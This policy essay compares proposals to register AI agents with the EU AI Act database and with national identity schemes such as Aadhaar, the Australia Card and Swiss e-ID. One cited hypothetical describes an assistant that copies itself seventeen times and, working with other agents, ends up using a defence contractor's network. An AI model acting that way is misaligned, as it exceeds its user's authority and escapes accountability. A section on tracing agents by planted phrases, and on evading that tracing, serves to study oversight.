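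The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a database of AI systems for uses it lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. Each system's supplier must enter its name and contact details, the system's purpose and whether the system is still on the market. Public authorities that use such a system must register too. Most entries will be open to the public, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only regulators can read.

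An entry for a recruitment tool will therefore identify the software company but none of the applicants. Information about applicants is more likely to appear in the event logs that the Act requires high-risk systems to record automatically as they operate. Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but the logs do not go into the public database. This separation matters more than the retention period because it lets the public learn about the system without learning about the people it assessed.

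These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The Commission also proposed to cut back the register to save companies paperwork. Under the original Act, a supplier whose system served a listed use had to register even if it argued that the system was not high-risk, for instance because it only did a narrow preparatory task. The Commission wanted to remove that duty. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change, as did digital rights groups, who feared that companies would quietly exempt themselves. Parliament and the member states kept the duty. Rights groups had earlier objected that the police and migration entries would be secret.

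Much the same kinds of groups oppose national identity registers, but they wanted this register to be larger and more public. Their position is consistent because this register exposes companies and public bodies that make decisions about people. The objections to registration itself came mostly from businesses worried about the burden.

Only some AI agents will fall under these rules. An agent that ranks job applicants for an employer probably would, but one that books its user's holidays would not.

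### When a thing stands in for a person

Whether people treat a register of things as a register of people seems to depend on whether each thing is tied to one person, how much the records reveal about that person, and who can see them.

| Thing | Whose is it? | What the records reveal | Who can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby drone | Usually one person's | Short outdoor flights and where the pilot stood | Anyone nearby, but only officials can look up the name |
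| Personal website name before 2018 | One person's | A home address and phone number, alongside whatever she published | Anyone |
| High-risk AI system | A company's or public body's | What the system is for and who supplies it | Mostly the public |
| Company's service agent | A company's | The company's conduct, and customers' details if there is a log | Depends on the scheme |
| Personal assistant | One person's | Her purchases, plans, worries and contacts | Depends on the scheme |

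Linking a machine to one person is not enough to cause serious resistance, since most drivers accept number plates. The link becomes a problem when the records are revealing or too many people can read them. A change in either can turn an accepted register into a disputed one, as cameras did with number plates. ICANN made WHOIS much less intrusive by closing it to the public, although registrars still held the same names. The drone protests were also partly about money. The three features described here (a personal link, revealing records and wide access) were drawn from these three registers, so they still need testing on other cases.

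Registering an airline's refund agent would be similar to registering a high-risk AI system in the EU database. A public entry that names the airline and describes what the agent may decide would not expose anyone's private life, and customers might find it useful. The agent's logs, however, contain passengers' complaints and perhaps their medical reasons for cancelling. For a company's agent, the comparison with registering a machine works well as long as the logs are kept separate from the register.

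A passenger's own assistant acts for her across most of her life, so a list of its actions is largely a list of hers. Classifying the assistant as a thing does not change what the records contain. Even a bare register entry would matter for her privacy if services attached its number to everything the assistant did, as WHOIS attached a blogger's home address to everything on the blog.

Many agents are neither clearly corporate nor clearly personal. A self-employed plumber's agent is both a business tool and a record of his working day. Someone who runs her own software may look like a company on paper. Senator Warner's bill, for example, treats her as a provider. A law could follow NIS2 and publish only the details of companies, but a fraudster would then have a reason to pose as a private individual, and investigators would still need a way to find him.

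The comparison with machines also fails because AI agents are harder to count. A drone has one body and one serial number. Arbel and colleagues imagine a woman who lets an AI assistant improve her home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents based on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI tells her that her network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

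One proposal is to register a new kind of company, run by AI but owned by identifiable humans. Every legally recognised action would carry the company's digital certificate. Because the register would identify the owners instead of the machines, investigators could trace an action to them without deciding how many agents had taken part. This would suit a business, but if people needed such a company to use a personal assistant, the register would again become a list of people.

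### Tracing an agent without registering it

The planted-phrase method of Chocron and colleagues is another way to find an agent's owner. They define "agent attribution" as working out who deployed an agent from an observed interaction. Investigators can already do this by combining records from platforms, networks and payment companies, but Chocron and colleagues argue that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, which will be too slow if agents cause many incidents.

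In the simple version, an authorised body plants an exact string, such as a made-up reference code, and the provider searches its logs for it. A fraudster can defeat this by using another program to reword every message before it reaches the provider's model.

The researchers therefore also hide the signal in meaning. For example, the person answering a scam call could steer the conversation towards an unusual combination of topic and tone. The scammer's software has to pass on what the victim is talking about for the agent to respond convincingly, so removing the signal makes the scam less effective. In tests on real agents, exact codes identified the right session almost perfectly when the owner was not trying to hide, and the hidden signals remained detectable despite attempts to remove them.

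This method does well at limiting who can look. Ordinary requests don't have to carry a name or lasting number, and the authorised body learns about an account only after it has an incident to investigate. Like the final drone rule, the method leaves most activity out of government records. But the provider still holds revealing records, because it must keep readable logs of everyone's sessions for long enough to search them. The researchers assume that the provider will answer only authenticated requests for account information that have a legitimate basis, limit their number and keep them for audit. A law would have to make these duties, particularly because the provider also keeps each request secret from the agent's owner.

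The method also requires somebody to plant the signal while the agent is still reading, so it suits a scam caller who rings every day better than an agent that empties an account once and disappears. In the second case, investigators would need ordinary evidence or an identifier that the agent had shown at the time.

### The missing survey

No published survey seems to ask the public directly about registering AI agents or logging what they do. The comments on Remote ID are a poor substitute. Drone hobbyists had a strong interest in the rule and organised around it, and they objected to costs and lost flying sites as well as to surveillance.

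A survey experiment could test whether ownership and access matter as much as these registers suggest. Researchers could describe the same register to all respondents but tell half that it covers companies' service agents and half that it covers personal assistants. They could also vary whether the register holds only a name or a record of actions, and whether the public, the police or only a court can open it. If support were about the same for both kinds of agent, people would be treating agents as machines. If support were much lower for personal assistants, especially when the register records actions, that would suggest people feel they are being registered themselves.

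## What separated the schemes that lasted from those that were dropped

Identity schemes for people have a longer and better documented history than registers of AI agents or drones. The tables below cover 14 schemes from eight countries, starting with how each was meant to work.

| Scheme | Compulsion | Register and log of use | Issuer | Limits on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, identity cards (2006) | Planned, through passports | Central register with a log of checks | State | Five broad purposes |
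| Britain, digital ID (2025) | At first for proving the right to work, then none | Never built | State | Mainly illegal working; never became law |
| Australia Card (1985) | In practice, for work, benefits and banking | Central register; payments reported under the number | State | Loose; agencies kept proposing more uses |
| Australia, tax file number (1988) | In practice, through a higher tax rate | Tax Office records, later matched with welfare data | State | Tax, then steadily wider |
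| Australia, digital ID (2024) | None, and most services must offer an alternative | No central register; limits on using login records | Public bodies and companies | Detailed, in the Act |
| US, Social Security number (1936) | In practice, for work, tax and benefits | Wage records; many other files use the number | State | None on outside use until 1974, then weak |
| US, REAL ID (2005) | Flyers need it or another accepted document | State databases open to one another | States | Flights, certain federal buildings and similar uses |
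| India, Aadhaar (2009) | For many benefits | Central register; log of checks | State | Narrowed by a court, later widened |
| Jamaica, first law (2017) | Yes, with a criminal penalty | Central register; no time limit on records of checks | State | Broad, including statistics |
| Jamaica, second law (2021) | None in law | Central register with narrower uses | State | Enrolling people and checking identity |
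| Kenya, Huduma Namba (2018) | Forbidden by a court | Central database | State | No full rules until 2020 |
| Switzerland, first e-ID (2021 vote) | None | Issuers log each login for six months | Mainly companies | Running the e-ID |
| Switzerland, second e-ID (2025 vote) | None | Data on the phone; no central record of where people use it | State | Data minimisation as a principle |
| Estonia, identity card (2002) | From age 15 | Separate databases, one number, access logs | State | Legal limits on each agency's access |

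The second table shows what happened to them. A dash means that no breach played a notable part in the dispute.

| Scheme | Breach | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, identity cards | Tax authority lost 25 million people's records | NO2ID and, by 2010, two large parties | Parliament repealed it in 2010 |
| Britain, digital ID | – | Nearly 3 million petitioners | Burnham dropped it in 2026 |
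| Australia Card | – | The Senate and a campaign of left and right | Hawke dropped it in 1987 |
| Australia, tax file number | – | Privacy advocates | Lasted and grew |
| Australia, digital ID | – | Some senators | In force |
| US, Social Security number | Equifax | Individuals who refused to give it | Lasted and grew |
| US, REAL ID | – | About two dozen states and a mixed coalition | Lasted after long delays |
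| India, Aadhaar | Repeated leaks | A retired judge and other petitioners | Supreme Court upheld most of it |
| Jamaica, first law | – | The opposition party | Supreme Court struck it down |
| Jamaica, second law | – | Civil society groups seeking changes | In use |
| Kenya, Huduma Namba | – | Minority and human rights groups | Court stopped the card; a successor went ahead |
| Switzerland, first e-ID | – | Digital rights groups and the left | 64.4% voted no |
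| Switzerland, second e-ID | – | Two small parties and most SVP voters | 50.4% voted yes; launch delayed |
| Estonia, identity card | Faulty chips in 2017 | Few | In daily use |

### Redesigned schemes and their exceptions

Switzerland, Jamaica and Australia each followed a failed scheme with one that voters or parliament accepted. The new schemes have no single feature in common. Jamaica made enrolment voluntary but kept a central register. Both Swiss e-IDs were voluntary, so the main changes were to the issuer and the record of logins. Australia's digital ID has no single number or central register, but it came 37 years after the Australia Card.

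In each country, though, the new scheme removed something that had helped defeat the old one. The Swiss Federal Council, for example, attributes the 2021 defeat mainly to the plan for private companies to issue the e-ID. This pattern is easy to find in hindsight, and Britain is a counterexample. Starmer's government also gave way on the main objection, compulsion at work, but its digital ID scheme still failed.

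Other schemes lasted without meeting their critics' objections. Aadhaar kept its central register, and Estonia's card is still compulsory. Making a scheme voluntary does not guarantee support either. Voters rejected the first Swiss e-ID by almost two to one, although it was voluntary. gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse September 2025* (2025) reports that 67% of voters agreed with the argument that the second e-ID was voluntary and free, but many of them must have voted against it.

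Limits on a scheme's purpose don't predict its survival well either. Starmer's digital ID had one of the narrowest purposes in the table and never launched, while the Social Security number lasted and acquired dozens of uses. The tax file number also outlasted its original limits. One of the people behind the LSE's report on the British cards told the Indian magazine Frontline that identity systems performed best when they had clear and focused purposes. That may be true of how well the systems work, as distinct from how long they last.

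### An experiment with the British cards

These cases can't isolate the effect of design because the countries differ in too many other ways. An experiment from 2005 comes closer. Joinson, Paine and colleagues surveyed 1,122 members of a panel of Open University students while the identity cards bill was before Parliament (*Watching me, watching you*, 2006). People rated their attitude to the cards from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), read one randomly chosen description of how the scheme might work, and rated their attitude again.

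The descriptions differed in how people enrolled and where their details were kept. In the stricter version of enrolment, the government summoned people to a processing centre for fingerprints, an iris scan and a photograph, and could fine them up to £2,500 for refusing. In the milder version, they went to a post office kiosk when they liked and chose which biometric to give. Their details went either into a central government database or onto the card, with a backup held by a trusted third party such as a bank.

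Support fell by an average of 1.2 points among people who read about strict enrolment and a central database, a combination close to the government's plan. It fell by only 0.35 points among those who read about the kiosk and the third party, as in the LSE's alternative. Support fell for every version, probably because none of the descriptions mentioned benefits.

This is good evidence that design matters, but the effects were small. The enrollment method explained about 3% of the variation in how much attitudes changed, and the type of database explained about 1%. People's initial views predicted their final views much better than either.

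Everyone in the experiment was also told to assume that cards would be compulsory, so it compared two ways of making people enrol, not a compulsory card with a voluntary one. The central database was open to other departments, the police, and approved banks and employers, so people may have disliked the wide access more than the central storage.

The government cited its own research, which found about 70% support for its approach. Joinson and colleagues point out that this research varied only the cost of the scheme and didn't mention the register. It therefore could not show whether people accepted the register, the part of the scheme that critics objected to most.

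### Trust in government and in the issuer

Trust helps explain why Estonians accept a compulsory identity card while the British have rejected milder schemes. The best experimental evidence comes from a related subject, digital money that a central bank would issue directly to the public. In *Who wants privacy anyway?*, Srivastava (2026) asked people in the United States and India to choose between hypothetical versions of this money that differed in privacy, government control, cost, speed and other features.

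Cost and speed mattered most in both the United States and India. When offered a version with full privacy, Americans chose it 59.8% of the time and Indians 52.0%. Within each country, people's trust in the central bank, experience of fraud and use of cryptocurrency made little difference to what they chose. The paper gives two counts of its tests for such differences. In the first, one result in 36 was significant, and in the second, 6.7% of 462 were, both close to what chance would produce.

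Srivastava concludes that good design cannot substitute for a credible institution. The results fit this conclusion, but America and India differ in many ways besides the credibility of their institutions. In the one exception, Americans who doubted that the central bank would protect their privacy chose fully private versions 62.7% of the time, compared with 57.7% for those who trusted it. If that difference is real, it complicates the conclusion, because design matters most to people who distrust the issuer. In a Korean experiment that the paper cites, stronger privacy raised people's willingness to use digital money by as much as 64% for payments such as medical bills, which suggests that design also matters more when records are sensitive.

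British evidence also suggests that trust affects support for digital ID. The Tony Blair Institute's *What Does the UK Public Think About Digital ID?* (2026) reports a survey of 4,008 adults in March 2024, 2,028 of whom answered again in January 2026. People who distrusted at least three of six public bodies to look after their data were far more likely to oppose digital ID. The institute campaigns for digital ID, and its founder introduced the 2006 ID cards. Its measure of trust also overlaps with the opposition it is meant to explain, because someone who expects the state to lose her data already has a reason to oppose the scheme.

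People's trust also depends on who else might run a scheme. Computer Weekly's *DSIT publishes results of public digital identity trust consultation* reports that participants in a British government exercise distrusted the government but thought a public or non-profit body might be more trustworthy than a company. Kostic (2024) asked 306 people to rank possible operators of an app for storing identity documents. The state was ranked first most often, but a private company had a better average rank, presumably because many people put the state near the bottom. Swiss voters were similarly divided over whether the state should be the issuer.

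Trust in government cannot easily explain why Switzerland and Jamaica each rejected one scheme and accepted another a few years later, because trust would have had to rise quickly and there is no sign that it did. The design of the schemes and the parties' response to it therefore explain more of the change within each country than trust does. Trust explains more of the difference between countries.

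### Need for the service

Some schemes may last because people cannot manage without them. In their June 2025 review of published information on ID systems in India, Estonia, Singapore, Brazil, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan, Larkin and DiResta found fairly high adoption whether or not the law required people to enrol. They attributed this to people's need for an ID to get public services, bank accounts and SIM cards.

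A legal requirement evidently isn't enough to get people to enrol. Nigeria's ID number is mandatory, but the country had issued only 118.4 million by March 2025, against a target of 180 million by the end of 2026. Pakistan's ID is not strictly compulsory, but people need it for benefits, public schools and bank accounts, and about 96% of the population has one. After the government tied a poverty relief programme to the ID, the number of adults issued one rose by 72% within four years.

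Japan's optional identity card achieved fairly high adoption without much trust. By 2023, about 77% of the population had applied for one. But in a poll that July, 58% opposed using the card for health care, and 80% didn't believe the government could fix the problems with linking health records to it. The government still replaced health insurance cards with the identity card in December 2024.

Usefulness can also produce real support, as it seems to have done in Estonia. *State surveillance in the digital age* (Turha, Vrhovec and Bernik, 2024) found that Slovenians who thought a state register of people's trustworthiness would be useful had a better opinion of it. This is weak evidence, because the 147 respondents came from social media, and people who already like an idea may call it useful for that reason.

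A population register might also make a new identity scheme easier to accept, since people have already given the state their details. Estonia fits this explanation, and so do Britain and Australia, which had no such register and rejected central ones. But Aadhaar spread in a country where many people had no birth certificate, and the first Swiss e-ID failed despite existing government registers. In Kenya, existing papers were part of the problem, because some minorities had struggled to get them.

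Legal tradition also fails to explain which schemes lasted. An Australian parliamentary committee observed in 1986 that every common law country had rejected a national identity card. But India, Kenya and Jamaica, which also inherited English common law, now have national identity numbers.

### Cost and changes of government

Cost has helped opponents more often than it has ended schemes. In the Tony Blair Institute's analysis, the best predictor of support for digital ID was the belief that it would be good value in the long run. US states fought REAL ID partly over its cost, but it survived. The Australia Card failed even though its supporters expected it to raise money.

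A change of leadership ended both British schemes. In 2026 the change was probably decisive, because public opinion was not overwhelmingly hostile by then. The institute found 43% in favour of digital ID that January and 37% against, and Burnham dropped the scheme six months later.

Elsewhere, schemes have survived changes of government. Hundreds of millions of people in India already had an Aadhaar number when the country elected a new government in 2014, and that government passed a dedicated law for Aadhaar in 2016. REAL ID has outlasted several changes of party in the White House. A new president in Kenya dropped the Huduma name but introduced a similar number. The Australia Card, by contrast, failed under the government that had proposed it.

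The clearest difference between the schemes that lasted and those that failed is how many people and organisations relied on them when the crisis came. Britain's cards had few holders, and its digital ID, the Australia Card, Jamaica's first scheme and the first Swiss e-ID had no users. Aadhaar, the Social Security number and Estonia's card were part of daily life before their most serious crises. Kenya was an intermediate case, because officials had registered tens of millions of people but few services depended on the new card when the court stopped it.

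This pattern is partly circular, since a scheme has to last before anyone can rely on it. It also doesn't explain why voters approved the second Swiss e-ID when it had no users. But it suggests that opponents have their best chance of stopping a scheme before it launches, and that a scheme can become hard to remove before the public has had much chance to judge it.

### Coalitions of left and right

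The campaigns against the Australia Card, Britain's identity cards and REAL ID united people who disagreed about most other things. In a paper published by the Australian Privacy Foundation, Simon Davies wrote that libertarians and conservatives tended to dislike identity cards because they expanded government power. He found that the left was often split, with a significant number opposing the cards on human rights grounds.

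These groups could work together because they only had to agree on stopping the scheme. A trade unionist and a mining executive could both campaign against the Australia Card without agreeing on how to catch tax cheats. Such alliances were easy to form, but changing the scheme could easily split them. For example, once the Swiss left had the state-issued e-ID it wanted, the remaining opponents had to rely on different, mostly more conservative voters.

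Opponents also tended to care more than supporters. In the experiment by Joinson and colleagues, 63% of people against identity cards were strongly against them, while 44% of those in favour were strongly in favour. A committed minority can gather signatures, refuse to enrol or turn out at public meetings, so overall support is a poor guide to how much trouble a scheme will face.

Broad alliances mattered less in court. One retired judge could bring the case against Aadhaar, and a single opposition politician got Jamaica's first law struck down. In Kenya, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Katiba Institute represented particular concerns rather than a majority of the population. Opponents needed evidence and legal arguments to persuade judges, whereas in Britain and Australia they had to persuade politicians that the scheme would lose them votes.

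The same people sometimes worked on more than one campaign. After the Australia Card, Davies directed Privacy International, which opposed such schemes. EFF's *Biometric ID Database Dismantled In Face of Public Opposition* lists him as one of three people who coordinated and mentored the LSE's study of the British cards, and calls it nonpartisan and unaffiliated with any campaign. His involvement is a reason to check the study's cost estimates carefully.

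### When people learned the details

Davies, an opponent of the Australia Card, says that support for it began at 70% and that a television network's poll in the last days of the campaign found 90% opposed. Clarke, another opponent, describes a smaller reversal. The scheme's details gave people practical reasons to worry. For example, an employer who paid a worker without a card would have faced a $20,000 fine.

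Early support for the British cards was also less firm than it looked. Infinite Ideas Machine's *Good ol' Grauniad*, a post on a campaigner's blog, criticised ministers for repeatedly citing 80% support when other polls had found as little as 61%. According to the post, the poll behind the 80% figure also found that 48% of people would not want to pay for a card and that 60% had little or no confidence that the government could introduce cards without hitches.

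The Tony Blair Institute's survey is more useful than most because the same people answered it twice. Between 2024 and 2026, 35% became less favourable to digital ID and 25% became more favourable. Separate polls would have hidden much of this movement. Young adults changed most. Their support fell from 62% to 40%, while people aged 65 and over became slightly more favourable.

Learning more can increase support. The institute also showed people short descriptions of how digital ID could help, such as Estonia's faster public services. Between one in ten and one in six of those who had opposed digital ID then supported it. These descriptions gave only the case in favour, whereas the 2005 experiment left out the benefits and reduced support. People in a real campaign would hear both sides, so neither study shows where opinion would settle.

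Swiss opinion on the e-ID was already firmer. gfs.bern found that 64% of voters in 2025 knew from the start how they would vote, and 81% found the proposal fairly easy to understand. Many had voted on an e-ID four years earlier, which may be why fewer of them changed their minds during the campaign.

### Breaches that strengthened critics

No breach in the table ended a scheme by itself. Estonia repaired its cards, India kept Aadhaar through repeated leaks, and American agencies kept using the Social Security number after the Equifax breach. The discs that Britain's tax authority lost in 2007 did more political damage, perhaps because the identity register was still mostly a plan and people could refuse it without losing anything they already used, but the government continued the scheme until it lost an election.

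Some identity schemes may have lasted partly because people did not lose confidence in their documents when a criminal misused them. *Identity theft and societal acceptability of electronic identity* (Tiits, Kalvet and McBee, 2024) reports a survey of 2,950 adults in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States. People whose identity documents someone had misused, or tried to misuse, were no less confident in the security of those documents. They may have blamed the thief instead of the issuer. But the survey included only a limited number of victims for each type of document, so it could have missed a modest loss of confidence. The finding also may not apply when a government loses millions of records.

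About 60% of respondents accepted a unified national registry of names, photographs and fingerprints, and about a quarter were undecided. That is more support for a central registry than the British and Australian disputes would suggest, but the survey question was about a registry in general, not a particular plan. Respondents were warier of companies, with 30% opposed to the government sharing identity document data with banks.

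In Japan, officials linked more than 7,400 people's numbers to the wrong health information, according to Larkin and DiResta. The mistakes contributed to public distrust of the card, but the government still expanded it. A breach or error of this kind can happen only once a scheme holds data, and by then people usually depend on it. The record therefore cannot show what a serious breach would do to a scheme that people could easily abandon.

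### A small and contested sample

Fourteen schemes are too few to distinguish between this many explanations, and some schemes were influenced by earlier ones in the same country. Australians judged their digital ID with the Australia Card in mind, and Swiss voters judged the second e-ID against the first. Some outcomes may also change. REAL ID looked like a failure in 2010, and the second Swiss e-ID has yet to launch.

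Most of these schemes are also in the table because people fought over them. Davies wrote in 2004 that opposition to identity cards over the previous 15 years had been "confined to a handful of countries". Belgium and Spain, for instance, have compulsory cards but are not in the table. The sample therefore makes resistance look more common than it is, and including Estonia is not enough to correct for this. A fairer test would take every identity scheme that governments proposed in a given period, including those that hardly anyone opposed, and record each scheme's design before looking at its outcome.
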